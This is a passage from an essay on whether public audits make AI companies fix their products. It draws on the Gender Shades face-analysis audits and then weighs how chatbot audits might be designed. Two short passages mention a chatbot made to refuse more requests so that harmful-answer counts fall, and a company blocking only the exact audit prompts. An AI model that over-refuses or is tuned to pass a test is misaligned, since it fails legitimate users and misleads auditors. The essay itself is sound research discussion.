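None of these studies links a change in refusals to a published failure. To do so, researchers would need regular measurements from before and after publication, for the company concerned and for similar companies that had not drawn attention. Otherwise, a change after publication might just be part of an industry-wide trend.

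### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

The closest thing to such a test comes from face-analysis software. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They tested how well each product identified the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

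Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
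| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The average error rate of the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. The two unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in 2018, close to the named companies' initial rate. This pattern would be expected if the audit had pushed the named companies to fix their products while the rest of the industry barely improved.

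Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which is a serious gap in the evidence. They might have started with much higher error rates and improved just as quickly. With only five companies, the three that were named would also have had a one in ten chance of ending up as the best three even if being named had no effect. The large improvement at each named company makes luck a less likely explanation, but companies that were already planning an update would have improved anyway.

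The audit also can't isolate the effect of publicity. The researchers sent the companies the results before publication, and some engineers may have fixed a fault just because they learned of it. If so, a private report would have worked as well as a public one.

There is good reason to doubt that chatbot companies would respond in the same way. Each face in this test has a correct label, and a company can make fewer mistakes on one group without making more on another. A chatbot company can reduce harmful answers by making its chatbot refuse more requests. An audit that counted only harmful answers would record this as an improvement, even if the chatbot had become useless to nurses and novelists.

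Photographs also don't change in response to a better product, whereas attackers look for new jailbreaks when old ones stop working. A company that blocks the exact prompts in an audit will do well if the auditors reuse them, but its model may be no safer against anyone else. Auditors would need new prompts of the same difficulty for the second test.

Chatbot companies also follow one another's scandals closely. Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in, although nobody had yet accused Anthropic of anything. If an audit of one company leads its rivals to improve too, comparing the companies named in the audit with those that weren't will underestimate the audit's effect, and could miss it entirely.

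A better experiment would test ten chatbots on matched harmful and harmless requests, publish the results for five chosen at random, and test all ten again six months later with new requests. Keeping the other five results secret would be hard to justify if one of them revealed a serious danger. The auditors could privately warn the developers of those five at once, but the experiment would then measure what publicity adds to a private warning.
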